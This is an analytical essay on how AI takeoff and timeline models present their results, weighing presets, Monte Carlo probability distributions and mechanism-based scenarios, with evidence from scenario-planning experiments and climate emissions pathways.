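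GATE has no middle run, but readers can treat its default settings as one. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* introduced the model by its "headline grabber", a default run in which the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Epoch AI says such results are not its own forecasts, but this disclaimer is easy to miss because Epoch AI also introduced them with phrases such as "GATE predicts". In an online discussion of the release, one reader took growth of 30% a year as a sign that Epoch AI expected AGI. Another called this ironic because they had understood the model to play down AI's effects over the next decade or two.

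A summary of a result can also leave out a condition. The title *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* does not mention the best-guess preset behind the figure, so people who read only the title would not know that the figure depends on it. After another user tried the aggressive preset, Kannegieter agreed that "adds five years under 'Best Guess' parameters" would have been better, and added that the delay was even longer with the conservative preset. The system worked here as its supporters hope, since a second user could load another preset and find the missing condition.

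### Experiments on scenarios and judgement

No one appears to have tested how readers of AI takeoff models interpret presets. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people used scenarios to forecast sales, choose investments or manage fisheries.

One hope is that seeing a conservative and an aggressive run will make readers less certain of any single date, but the evidence is mixed. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, describe two earlier experiments. In one, MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as market share after using scenarios. In the other, psychology undergraduates became more confident in their fifty-year forecasts of things like world population.

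Phadnis and colleagues worked with experts, mostly executives and government planners, in three workshops on American transport. The experts judged which investments, such as highways and rail lines, an agency should make for the next 30 years, both before the workshop and again after considering several scenarios. Their average confidence did not change significantly at the first workshop, and at the second it was 81% both times.

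Although the averages were stable, the experts changed their recommendation, their confidence or both in 55% of 343 judgements at the first workshop and 69% of 285 at the second. The changes also depended on which scenario they had used. Each expert at the port spent the morning on a single scenario before seeing the full set. Experts became more favourable in 47% of all changed judgements, but in 63% of those where their group had found the investment useful in its scenario. A reader who sees only the aggressive run of an AI model might likewise shift toward plans that suit that run, which is a reason to publish the runs together.

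Experts who had been certain beforehand changed 37% of their judgements after the single scenario, compared with 71% for the whole group. If people who follow AI closely respond similarly, presets may most influence readers who have not yet made up their minds.

The third workshop gives the defenders some support. Its 27 experts chose among four ways of committing money, from funding specific projects to reserving it for a general purpose. After they had seen several scenarios, the least flexible option fell from 65% of their choices to 50%. None of the workshops had a control group, though, so a day of discussion with other experts might have had some of the same effect. The scenarios were also richer than typical presets. Phadnis and colleagues built four detailed narratives with a method that combines different sources of uncertainty, while a conservative and an aggressive preset differ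 mainly in speed.

Better support comes from an experiment in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017), in which people used an interactive tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty. Some used a version based on scenarios and others a version based on forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those with scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that worked well across the whole range of uncertainty. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases. Defenders of presets make a similar claim, that a set of presets improves decisions even if it does not improve anyone's estimate of the date.

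Scenarios can make estimates worse. Goodwin and colleagues gave 68 business students twenty weeks of sales figures for each of six products and asked them to forecast the next week. One group saw only the figures. The other two also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other. The sales were artificial and varied randomly around an average of 125 units, so the ideal forecast was always 125.

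| Group | Students | Average error, in units |
|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 23 | 16.9 |
| Mild best and worst cases | 23 | 24.3 |
| Strong best and worst cases | 22 | 23.4 |

The errors were about 40% larger with scenarios, a difference of 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Forecasting software that used only the sales figures had an average error of 10.7.

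The students seem to have used the scenarios selectively. When the latest sales were above average, they paid attention to the best case and discounted the worst, and when sales were below average, they did the reverse. They therefore put even more weight on the latest figure, which was mostly noise. The scenarios did not make them less overconfident either. In all three groups, nearly every student greatly underestimated how much sales varied. Yet those who received scenarios gave them average scores of about 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting.

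The design put scenarios at a disadvantage, because nothing in them could have improved on a forecast of 125. A preset for an AI model may contain real information about, say, the cost of training, but people could easily read it just as selectively. After a month of impressive AI releases, readers may find the aggressive run convincing and ignore the conservative one, and after a disappointing month they may do the opposite. Publishing both would then reinforce whatever mood the news had created.

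Two other experiments suggest that scenarios can make people more confident in their forecasts without making them more accurate. Goodwin and colleagues describe a 1987 study by Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol that gave participants past sales along with an optimistic, a middle and a pessimistic scenario, the closest match to a three-part set of presets. Participants became more confident but no more accurate. *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (Önkal, Sayım and Gönül, 2013) gave people model forecasts with a best case, a worst case, both or neither. Scenarios raised confidence there too, even though participants gave ranges as well as single numbers.

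Reading one scenario can also change how people judge another. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gonul and colleagues asked people to forecast product demand and a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. In both experiments, people who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts, though logically it should have made no difference. The curves on a chart of AI progress are fixed, but readers still have to imagine what each would mean for jobs or security, so an aggressive run may seem more drastic beside a conservative one than it would alone.

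### Better labels

Defenders can accept much of this and blame the way authors present their runs. One remedy is better wording. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference a single word makes. They showed 264 British and other English-speaking graduates diagrams of the forces that affect COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the UK, then asked each person for a high and a low value for the following year. They asked one group for "probable" values, another for "plausible" ones and the third for "surprising" ones.

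For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was £174,000 or more with "surprising", £83,000 to £100,000 with "plausible" and £66,000 to £85,000 with "probable". The ranges for "surprising" were wider than those for "plausible" by 0.66 standard deviations for house prices and 0.29 for deaths. The ranges for "plausible" and "probable" differed less, by 0.27 standard deviations for house prices and 0.19 for deaths, and the difference for deaths was not statistically significant.

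This suggests that "plausible" is a poor label for a run that an author considers unlikely, since many people will take it to mean "probable". "Surprising if true" might work better for the aggressive and conservative presets. But Derbyshire and colleagues asked people to come up with their own extremes, whereas readers of a preset receive someone else's. In the sales experiment, where students received finished scenarios, the strong wording had no more effect than the mild wording.

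Another remedy is to publish an even number of runs, so that there is no middle one. Climate researchers adopted four emissions pathways around 2010, choosing an even number partly because they expected people to take the middle of an odd number as the best estimate. They also named each pathway after the amount of extra energy that greenhouse gases would trap by 2100, rather than giving it a descriptive name. The highest pathway, RCP8.5, is named for 8.5 watts per square metre.

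Many scientists and journalists gave RCP8.5 a descriptive name anyway, "business as usual", as though it were the expected result of doing nothing new about climate change. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that this was misleading because RCP8.5 was an unlikely, high-risk case that required about five times as much coal use by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway the same year. It had matched total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1%, and they considered it useful for planning up to the middle of the century. A single label cannot convey that a pathway may describe the next few decades fairly well but the year 2100 poorly.

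The four pathways had no middle option, but readers still wanted to know what would happen by default, and they settled on the most extreme one. Readers could do the same with four AI presets unless the authors said which run, if any, they considered most likely.

Authors can also name runs after the people who believe in them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the AI Futures Model, which has settings that belong to individual authors. With a name attached, readers can see that a run is somebody's opinion and know whom to question. The name may also encourage them to choose the forecaster they trust instead of the values they find most convincing.

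Naming a run after its assumption avoids that problem. "AGI needs 3e29 FLOP" is hard to mistake for a plain prediction, and anyone who thinks the figure is wrong knows that the curve does not apply. Such a name suits the 2023 forecaster's run, in which one change produced most of the effect, but the Full Takeoff Model's aggressive preset changes too many values to list in a short name.

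## The case for probability distributions

Readers can learn from a clear label what a run assumes, but not how likely that scenario is, and many decisions depend on the likelihood. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now on preparations that prevent harm only if full automation arrives before 2030. If the chance of full automation by then is 10%, the preparations must prevent more than $10 billion of harm to be worthwhile, but if it is 28%, about $3.6 billion is enough. An aggressive preset that reaches full automation in 2027 doesn't include this probability, so the government would have to guess it.

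Some actions, such as drafting legislation, need no probabilities, but expensive preparations do, because people would regret them if AI progress turned out to be slow. Advocates of distributions therefore want modellers to say how likely the outcomes are before choosing individual runs to describe. Epoch AI took roughly this position in 2023 when it singled out the Monte Carlo analysis.

### How the 2023 analysis worked

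Each of the 10,000 runs drew nearly every parameter from the range between its conservative and aggressive values. As Davidson describes it, half of the probability lay on each side of the best guess. Within each half the draws were log-uniform, which makes a value between 1 and 10 as likely as one between 10 and 100. For example, with Davidson's plausible range for the effective FLOP gap, half the draws would fall between one and four orders of magnitude and half between four and eight.

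No run could therefore use a value more extreme than those in the outer presets. But if those values were the 5th and 95th percentiles, as in Epoch AI's code instructions, a tenth of the draws would fall outside them.

The AGI training requirement had its own distribution, which Davidson adapted from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 analysis. He raised the requirement by one order of magnitude because full automation is more demanding than the "transformative AI" that Cotra was forecasting. He also cut the probability that AGI needs more computation than evolution used, from 10% to 4%.

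Independent draws would have produced some odd combinations, such as booming investment in software research alongside stagnant investment in chips, so Davidson imposed a strong correlation between the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment. He also imposed two medium-strength correlations, so that a high training requirement tended to come with a wide gap and a low requirement with fast-growing investment. He thought he had probably set the correlations too high, which would make extreme outcomes too common. The hard limits on each parameter make such outcomes rarer.

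Some draws were also inconsistent with what AI can do today. For instance, a low training requirement combined with a wide gap can imply that existing AI already automates a large part of the economy. Whenever a draw implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, the program kept the training requirement and drew the other parameters again. This lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

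The table gives the results, along with those of an "aggressive" Monte Carlo analysis that uses lower training requirements. Takeoff durations cover only the runs that reached full automation before 2100.

| Percentile | Full automation, standard | Takeoff, standard (years) | Full automation, aggressive | Takeoff, aggressive (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029 | 0.8 | 2027 | 0.5 |
| 20th | 2032 | 1.2 | 2028 | 0.7 |
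| 50th | 2043 | 2.9 | 2033 | 1.7 |
| 80th | 2070 | 7.6 | 2044 | 3.9 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 2054 | 6.1 |

The published figures vary slightly. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the same website, gives a median AGI date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. One passage in Davidson's summary gives the 90th percentile for takeoff as 11 years, but his table has 12.5. These differences probably come from successive versions of the analysis, and they are small compared with the spread of the results.

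The runs also show which outcomes tend to occur together. When AGI is easy to train, takeoff is usually fast, partly because the gap cannot be wider than the distance from today's AI to AGI. Developers would also start crossing the gap while the largest training run still used a small share of the world's chips, which would leave them room to scale up quickly. Davidson estimated in 2023 that this share could grow by three to four orders of magnitude, but that by 2030 it could grow by only one or two. Someone who expects AGI soon therefore has reason to expect a fast takeoff too.

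### Why the best guess is not the middle

The best-guess preset reaches full automation in about 2040, earlier than both the median (2043) and the mean (2051) of the 10,000 runs. Its takeoff lasts 5.0 years, which is longer than the median of 2.9 years and close to the mean of 5.1. The near match with the mean looks like a coincidence.

Part of the difference comes from the inputs. Davidson estimates that the smaller median gap shortens takeoff from five years to about four. The possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work shortens it to about three. A smaller gap also delays full automation when the training requirement stays the same, which may be one reason the median date is later than the preset's.

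A central preset would probably not give the median date even if it set every input to its median. Suppose full automation required both enough chips and good enough algorithms, and each independently had a 50% chance of being ready by 2040. A run with both at their medians would give 2040. But the chance that both were ready by then would be only 25%, so the median date would be later.

The mean is later still because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. The 10th percentile is 14 years before the median, while the 80th is 27 years after it. When discussing its own forecasts, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said one reason for such long tails is that computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly in later decades. Progress that doesn't happen in the early years is therefore spread over many later ones.

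About 11% of the runs had not reached full automation by 2100, where the analysis stops, so the true mean must be later than 2051. A planner who expected full automation in 2051 would be too late in roughly six runs out of ten. For most purposes, the probability of full automation by a given year is more useful than any average.

Medians also mislead readers who combine them. The median takeoff, from AI that can automate 20% of tasks to full automation, is 2.9 years, even though the median dates for those two milestones, 2038 and 2043, are five years apart. This is possible because each median can come from a different run. Davidson gives the same warning about a list of growth rates. One year before full automation, the median doubling time is 0.2 years for software and 0.3 years for hardware, but there may be no run with both.

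A list of percentiles cannot replace a coherent model run. Modellers can provide both by calculating the distribution first, then choosing individual runs from it and stating where each falls in the distribution.

### One changed distribution

In the aggressive Monte Carlo analysis, the median AGI training requirement is about 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36. Davidson included this analysis because his own median was higher than some other people's. The change brings the median date forward by almost ten years and shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. It affects the slow runs even more, moving the 90th percentile date from after 2100 to 2054.

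All the other parameters still vary over their full ranges, so many of these runs include slow investment or poor returns to research. The aggressive preset shifts many parameters toward a faster takeoff at once, and its five-month takeoff is much shorter than the median of these runs.

In a 2023 online discussion, for example, a commenter used such a distribution to challenge a forecast that gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving before 2030. The aggressive Monte Carlo analysis gave full automation, a higher bar, about a 28% chance by then. The forecaster replied that the model left out regulation, coordinated delays, wars and the possibility of its own errors, and that robots were still unimpressive.

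The commenter accepted that delays were likely but thought there was at least a 20% chance that none would be significant. Even if every run with a significant delay missed 2030, that would leave a probability of 28% × 20%, or about 6%. The writer agreed that about 3% to 6% would have been more reasonable. The published figure later rose to 5% and then 18%, though the writer attributed most of the change to a forecasting website whose sliders could not produce the intended curve.

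The two never fully agreed, but they could work out how much of their disagreement was about delays. They could not have worked this out by comparing one person's aggressive preset with another's conservative one.

### Separate distributions for each forecaster

The main milestone in the AI Futures Project's model is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Simulations draw the parameters from each forecaster's distributions, and some parameters are correlated. For example, AI that improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at choosing research directions.

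In its Q2 2026 update, the AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate how capable an Automated Coder must be. The first extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the second extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the third uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The model combines the results in proportion to the weights each forecaster gives the methods.

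A simplified version of the uplift method has only three parameters. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently makes engineers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If current uplift were instead 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, reaching 20 would take almost four years with the other two estimates unchanged. Sampling the parameters turns disagreements of this kind into a range of dates.

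All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. But he chose the parameters for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but they admit they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. One of them, Eli Lifland, had seen the simplified uplift results before setting his uplift parameters.

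Forecasters then adjust the results for what the model leaves out. A third forecaster thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60%, and the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. This forecaster also adjusted the length of the later transition to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. In each simulation, a random draw capped the transition at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, to allow for the automation of hardware research. A separate draw set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for unknown bottlenecks.

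These forecasts can change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A probability distribution records what someone believes at a particular time, so readers need to know both the forecaster's name and the date.

### The dispute over emissions scenarios

Climate researchers had already argued about whether scenarios should have probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 without giving a probability for any of them. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in a *Nature* article, *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001). He argued that society must assess how likely warming is before it can combat it.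 He also worried that if experts gave no odds, politicians and other users would make up their own with less knowledge.

Two months later, Arnulf Grubler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the IPCC scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than try to guess which is most likely. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, but the coming century will happen only once. They added that population, income and technology depend on one another, so researchers cannot combine their values at will.

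The point about dependence applies to any Monte Carlo analysis that draws its parameters independently. Davidson's correlations partly answer it, although each one is itself a guess. The point about frequencies is harder to answer. People give sensible odds on one-off events such as elections, but forecasters can check their record on many elections, and nobody has a record on transitions to full automation.

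Probability distributions depend heavily on whose judgement goes into them. In one comparison, analysts put three sets of estimates for spending and algorithmic progress into the same model of AI timelines. The median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch AI's default values, 2052 with values from a group of experts and 2065 with values from superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting shorter-term questions. The chance of transformative AI by 2050 ranged from 70% to 38%, a disagreement that a single distribution would have hidden.

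Emissions also depend on what governments decide, and a forecast of those decisions is of little use to the people making them. In *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways*, Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005) avoided much of this problem by using probabilities for how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and for how much warming counts as dangerous, then comparing emissions pathways. A government could see how much each pathway reduced the risk without knowing which one the world would follow.

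AI forecasters can separate policy from other uncertainty in a similar way. Davidson made no allowance for an unusually large effort to slow AI down because of catastrophic risks. The AI Futures Project announced in its 2026 update that its forecasts assume progress as fast as technically feasible. Its earlier documentation implied that they were adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. Giving a separate distribution for each policy would make the policy assumption clear and let governments compare their options.

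### Doubt about the model itself

A distribution over one model's parameters still leaves out uncertainty about the model's structure. Cotra's analysis and Davidson's Full Takeoff Model give some idea of how much this can matter. With the same distribution of training requirements, the median date for AGI was 2053 in Cotra's analysis and 2043 in Davidson's. Davidson's model includes help from AI before AGI and larger spending on training runs, and lets developers use spare computing power to run AI for longer. Neither distribution accounts for the chance that the other model is better.

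In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa describes a similar problem with the AI Futures Model as it stood before the uplift and revenue methods. One of its 33 parameters controls whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete is easier than the last. Changing that parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate the parameter well, because task length is too poorly defined.

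Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and does not use task length. Kwa draws their values from triangular distributions, in which values near a peak are most likely and values outside a fixed range are impossible. One parameter is the share of AI research tasks that AI could automate in January 2026, which Kwa put between 25% and 50%. The median date for automating 99% of AI research was mid-2032.

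Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's results were fairly robust to simplification. He thought any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. But his simplified model keeps much of the AI Futures Model's structure, including the assumption that more effective compute steadily automates more research. He also took his ranges from educated guesses in other models and from asking around. So agreement between the two models is only limited evidence that their shared assumptions are right.

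Davidson adjusted his own results to allow for such errors. He raised the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, but also made takeoffs in general about 30% longer to account for slow deployment and data collection. His median stayed at three years, but the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles grew from 0.8–12.5 years to 0.3–20 years. The aggressive Monte Carlo analysis gave about a 30% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives an adjusted figure of about 40% for readers who prefer a median training requirement of 1e31 FLOP.

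Such adjustments can widen a distribution enough to include a data shortage or a sudden breakthrough, but they do not describe how either would unfold. A planner would need that description to recognise either one early, and this is the main argument for scenarios built on different mechanisms.

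## The case for scenarios built on different mechanisms

Every preset of the Full Takeoff Model follows the same order of events: more compute, then more automation, more investment and faster progress. No preset includes investors losing patience and withdrawing, or progress being delayed by the need for something that money cannot buy.

People who want scenarios built on different mechanisms argue that running all of a model's presets still leaves out every future in which events happen in a different order from the one the model assumes. This matters because two futures with the same takeoff date can call for different preparations. If takeoff is slow because chips are scarce, a government can track it by monitoring chip factories. But if it is slow because companies take years to reorganise, AI may already be capable of far more than anyone is using it for, and monitoring the factories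 wouldn't reveal that.

### Results inside a model and claims about the world

A critic of Davidson's model made this case by examining two of its best-known results. One is that, for a given AGI training requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI, because weaker AI has more time to help with research.

The critic accepted that this follows from the model's equations but denied that it establishes anything about the real world. That would require whatever makes takeoff slow to be independent of the other things that delay AGI. A single real-world cause may change several of the model's numbers together, whereas a user of the playground can change one and hold the rest fixed.

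Suppose, for example, that practical obstacles make the harder tasks difficult for AI to take over, which widens the gap. The same obstacles might make it harder for AI's work on one research task to make up for scarce human work on another. They might also leave customers willing to pay only for AI that is cheap to run, so developers could no longer compensate for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer. The critic entered all three changes, widening the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven, lowering ρ for research from −0.5 to −1.25, and switching off the option of longer thinking. With the training requirement unchanged, takeoff became slower and AGI came later, contrary to the supposed rule.

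Davidson's model produced this result too, so the example is really an argument for choosing parameters together. A Monte Carlo analysis can do that if the modeller knows which parameters to link, but Davidson's did not link the gap to ρ.

The critic's other example is harder to accommodate. Davidson had concluded that takeoff is unlikely to last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to train. The critic imagined a world in which AI takes over the easy tasks easily, but a lack of high-quality data holds it back on the harder ones. Investment in AI then falls, and AGI arrives late even though training it would not take an unusual amount of computation. The model doesn't include data shortages or investors pulling back in response, so someone who found this scenario plausible before using the playground has no reason to reject it because the model fails to produce it.

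Davidson also had an argument that did not depend on particular model runs. AI progress is already fast and will probably be faster once AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks, so if ten years at that speed is not enough to automate the remaining tasks, they must be far harder. The critic objected that this argument was circular if its premises came from the model, and that Davidson had not yet given other reasons for them. That is a little harsh, since measurements of recent progress in chips and algorithms support the premise about speed. But much of that progress came from rising investment, which stops in the critic's scenario.

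The critic argued that people need "bridging premises" to get from a model run to a forecast, meaning reasons to think that the quantities interact in the world as they do in the equations. Similarly, before game theorists treat a conflict as a Prisoner's Dilemma, they check that it involves at least two roughly rational parties who want different things. Davidson discussed at length what values the parameters should have, but the critic found no comparable list of conditions under which the model as a whole is reliable.

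Without such conditions, listing a model's omissions and the direction in which each one biases the result is not much use. The critic's comparison was a model that predicts how many meals people will eat next week by multiplying their number of children by a random number. Its inventor could warn that the estimate will be too low if people get hungrier, but the warning would not help anyone. The critic readily admitted that Davidson's work contains far more insight than this. Still, Davidson's adjustment for slow deployment and data collection is an improvement only if the unadjusted figures are roughly right.

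Reinterpreting a parameter can create new problems. The Full Takeoff Model covers the cognitive tasks of the early 2020s, but automation may create new jobs that AI cannot yet do. Davidson suggested that users who expect this should lower ρ and include the new tasks in the AGI training requirement. The critic pointed out that the requirement would then depend on when AGI arrives, since more new tasks will exist by 2045 than by 2030. Users would need to forecast AGI's arrival before they could set the requirement, which the model needs to produce that forecast.

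### Breakthroughs and slow organisations

Davidson analysed takeoff mostly on the assumption that AI's abilities increase continuously with training compute. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft described a future in which they do not, and would not have been shocked if a new technique took AI "rapidly over the finish line" within a few years. The precedent was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The nearest equivalent in Davidson's model is better software, but the reviewer thought chain of thought had made possible a new kind of thinking that would not show up in measures of efficiency.

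Even ordinary progress in algorithms might follow a different equation. In the Full Takeoff Model, software multiplies hardware, so an improvement is worth the same factor in a small training run as in a huge one. The reviewer cited a comparison of two designs for language models, the older LSTM and the transformer, in which the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. To match a transformer, an LSTM needed compute that rose as the 1.18th power of the transformer's. Going from a run of 1e24 FLOP to one of 1e36 would therefore increase the advantage by a factor of

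10^(12 × 0.18) ≈ 150.

Multiplying software by hardware leaves this factor out. Three advances of the same kind before AGI would make the error several million-fold. That figure is weak evidence, because the reviewer extended one comparison across twelve orders of magnitude. But an error that large would exceed Davidson's entire best-guess gap. No software parameter in the presets corrects for it, because each changes how fast software improves and leaves the multiplication in place.

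AI progress can also slow down because a needed breakthrough doesn't arrive. According to the *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, the AI designs of the early 2020s could not generalise reliably enough to do safety-critical work without people in control, and the wait for new ideas might delay Davidson's timeline. That assessment of language models is now old, but a missing breakthrough could still delay progress. A long wait followed by a jump also differs from a moderately slow takeoff, even if both end in the same year. During the wait, people could easily conclude that AI had stalled for good.

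Another possibility is that AI keeps improving quickly while the organisations around it change slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they expect the pace of social change to depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

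Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Someone who looks only at capability may expect superintelligent AI to quickly cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic may answer that clinical trials take years, however fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the trials, but think the analysis should start by asking whether regulators and researchers could make testing faster. The speed of the transition then depends on reforms that have no parameter in either the Full Takeoff Model or GATE.

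Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that people who are relaxed about extreme risks from AI often expect AGI very soon but a transformed world much later. Cotra suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress at the old pace each calendar year would bring if AI could do all the intellectual work in these fields by 2028. Two people could agree on every date in a preset and still give very different estimates.

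Slow adoption would not change the milestone dates in Davidson's model, but it could undermine the model's assumption that the wake-up in investment comes whether or not firms are using the AI. If firms take another decade to adopt the AI, the revenue that might have paid for larger training runs will arrive late, and investors may not wait for it.

Davidson partly allowed for the work of reorganising firms by choosing a smaller effective FLOP gap. The reviewer doubted that this was a good substitute. Growth that accelerates without limit requires the delay between an invention and its use to shrink toward zero. If every improvement needs at least a few months of reorganisation, that delay eventually limits the growth rate, however small the FLOP gap.

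Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests as AI improves, and the result could change quickly. Their article, which announces a new research organisation, gives no dates or quantities for this view, so nobody can yet compare it directly with a model run. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) quantifies a related idea, estimating that AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027 if AI improves slowly at the research judgement that is hardest to measure.

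### Separate storylines, several models

Climate researchers have a well-developed method for keeping such stories separate. Their four emissions pathways don't specify what kind of society emits the gases, so they also wrote five *Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (SSPs), published in full in 2017. The five storylines describe sustainable development, a middle road, rivalry between regions, deep inequality, and rapid growth based on fossil fuels. The researchers chose them to differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a warmer climate.

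Each SSP began as a written narrative. Demographers and economists turned the narratives into projections of population, education, urbanisation and income. Six teams then used their own models to work out energy use, land use and emissions. For each narrative, the researchers picked one team's run as the standard version and kept the others for comparison. Results that the six models agree on for a given narrative probably come from the narrative, while much of any disagreement comes from the choice of model.

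The sustainable and fossil-fuelled storylines would look alike on a scale from conservative to aggressive growth. In both, countries invest heavily in education and health, incomes rise quickly, and world population ends the century at around seven billion. But people turn to clean energy in the sustainable storyline and burn much more coal, oil and gas in the fossil-fuelled one, so without new climate policy their emissions diverge widely. The storylines also show where a policy would fail. In the world of regional rivalry, no model reached the lowest of the four emissions pathways, even though all the teams could reach it in the sustainable world.

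A comparable set for AI might look like this:

| Storyline | Order of events | Possible early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and investment | Automation attracts money, which buys more compute and more automation | Revenue, spending and capability rise together |
| Data shortage | AI takes over easy tasks, stalls on hard ones, and investors withdraw | Bigger training runs bring little improvement where good examples are scarce |
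| New technique | Progress is gradual until one idea produces a jump | A small AI model does what much larger ones could not |
| Slow organisations | AI can do most tasks years before firms and regulators let it | Test results improve much faster than productivity |

The Full Takeoff Model covers the compute storyline. The other storylines need their own equations, or at least changes to Davidson's. Two of them could also happen together, for instance if a new technique ended a data shortage.

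The SSPs did not solve every problem of presentation, since readers can still take the middle road as the forecast.

### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

Storylines depend on the imagination of their writers, whereas *exploratory modelling* has the computer do more of the search for scenarios. Its best-known early advocate was Steven Bankes of RAND. His paper *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992) distinguished between models that experiments have shown to predict well and models of things like wars and economies, which nobody can test that way. Bankes argued that a run of the second kind of model is an experiment that gives information about the model and should not count as a prediction.

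Bankes illustrated the danger with an invented story about military planners who want the best possible combat simulation. They include everything that might affect a battle, and the program grows to several million lines, with too many inputs for anyone to test them all. Now and then someone finds that a small change in one input reverses the outcome. The planners eventually abandon the simulation and start work on its successor.

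Bankes recommended using several smaller models, each designed for a particular question, because no conclusion is safe until someone has tried the alternatives. The aim is to argue for one policy over another, for example by showing that it still does best when the assumptions are deliberately slanted against it, which might be a strong argument. Bankes also warned that modellers describe in detail whatever they can model well and ignore the rest. AI forecasters face the same temptation, since computation is much easier to measure than the quality of training data or the willingness of firms to reorganise.

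*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) developed the distinction further, and researchers at RAND later added *scenario discovery*, a method for finding patterns in a large number of runs. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, described its purpose as identifying the conditions that could make a policy fail, so that decision-makers can hedge against them. The steps are:

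1. Analysts choose a policy and decide what would count as failure, such as a cost above a certain limit.
2. They run a simulation hundreds or thousands of times, with different combinations of values for whatever is uncertain.
3. They mark each run in which the policy fails.
4. An algorithm looks for a few simple conditions that the failures share.
5. The analysts describe those conditions as a scenario and look for ways to protect the policy against it.

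Most people use an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) for the fourth step. It starts with a "box" that contains all the runs. It then cuts a thin slice off one side, for example the runs with the highest fuel prices, choosing the slice that leaves the largest share of failures in the box. It repeats this many times, and the sides of the final box are the conditions of the scenario.

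*A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (Kwakkel, 2018) gives three standards for judging a box. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that are inside the box. *Density* is the share of runs inside it that are failures. *Interpretability* is higher when the box takes fewer conditions to describe. The three usually conflict, because a box with very high density tends to be small or complicated and to miss many failures.

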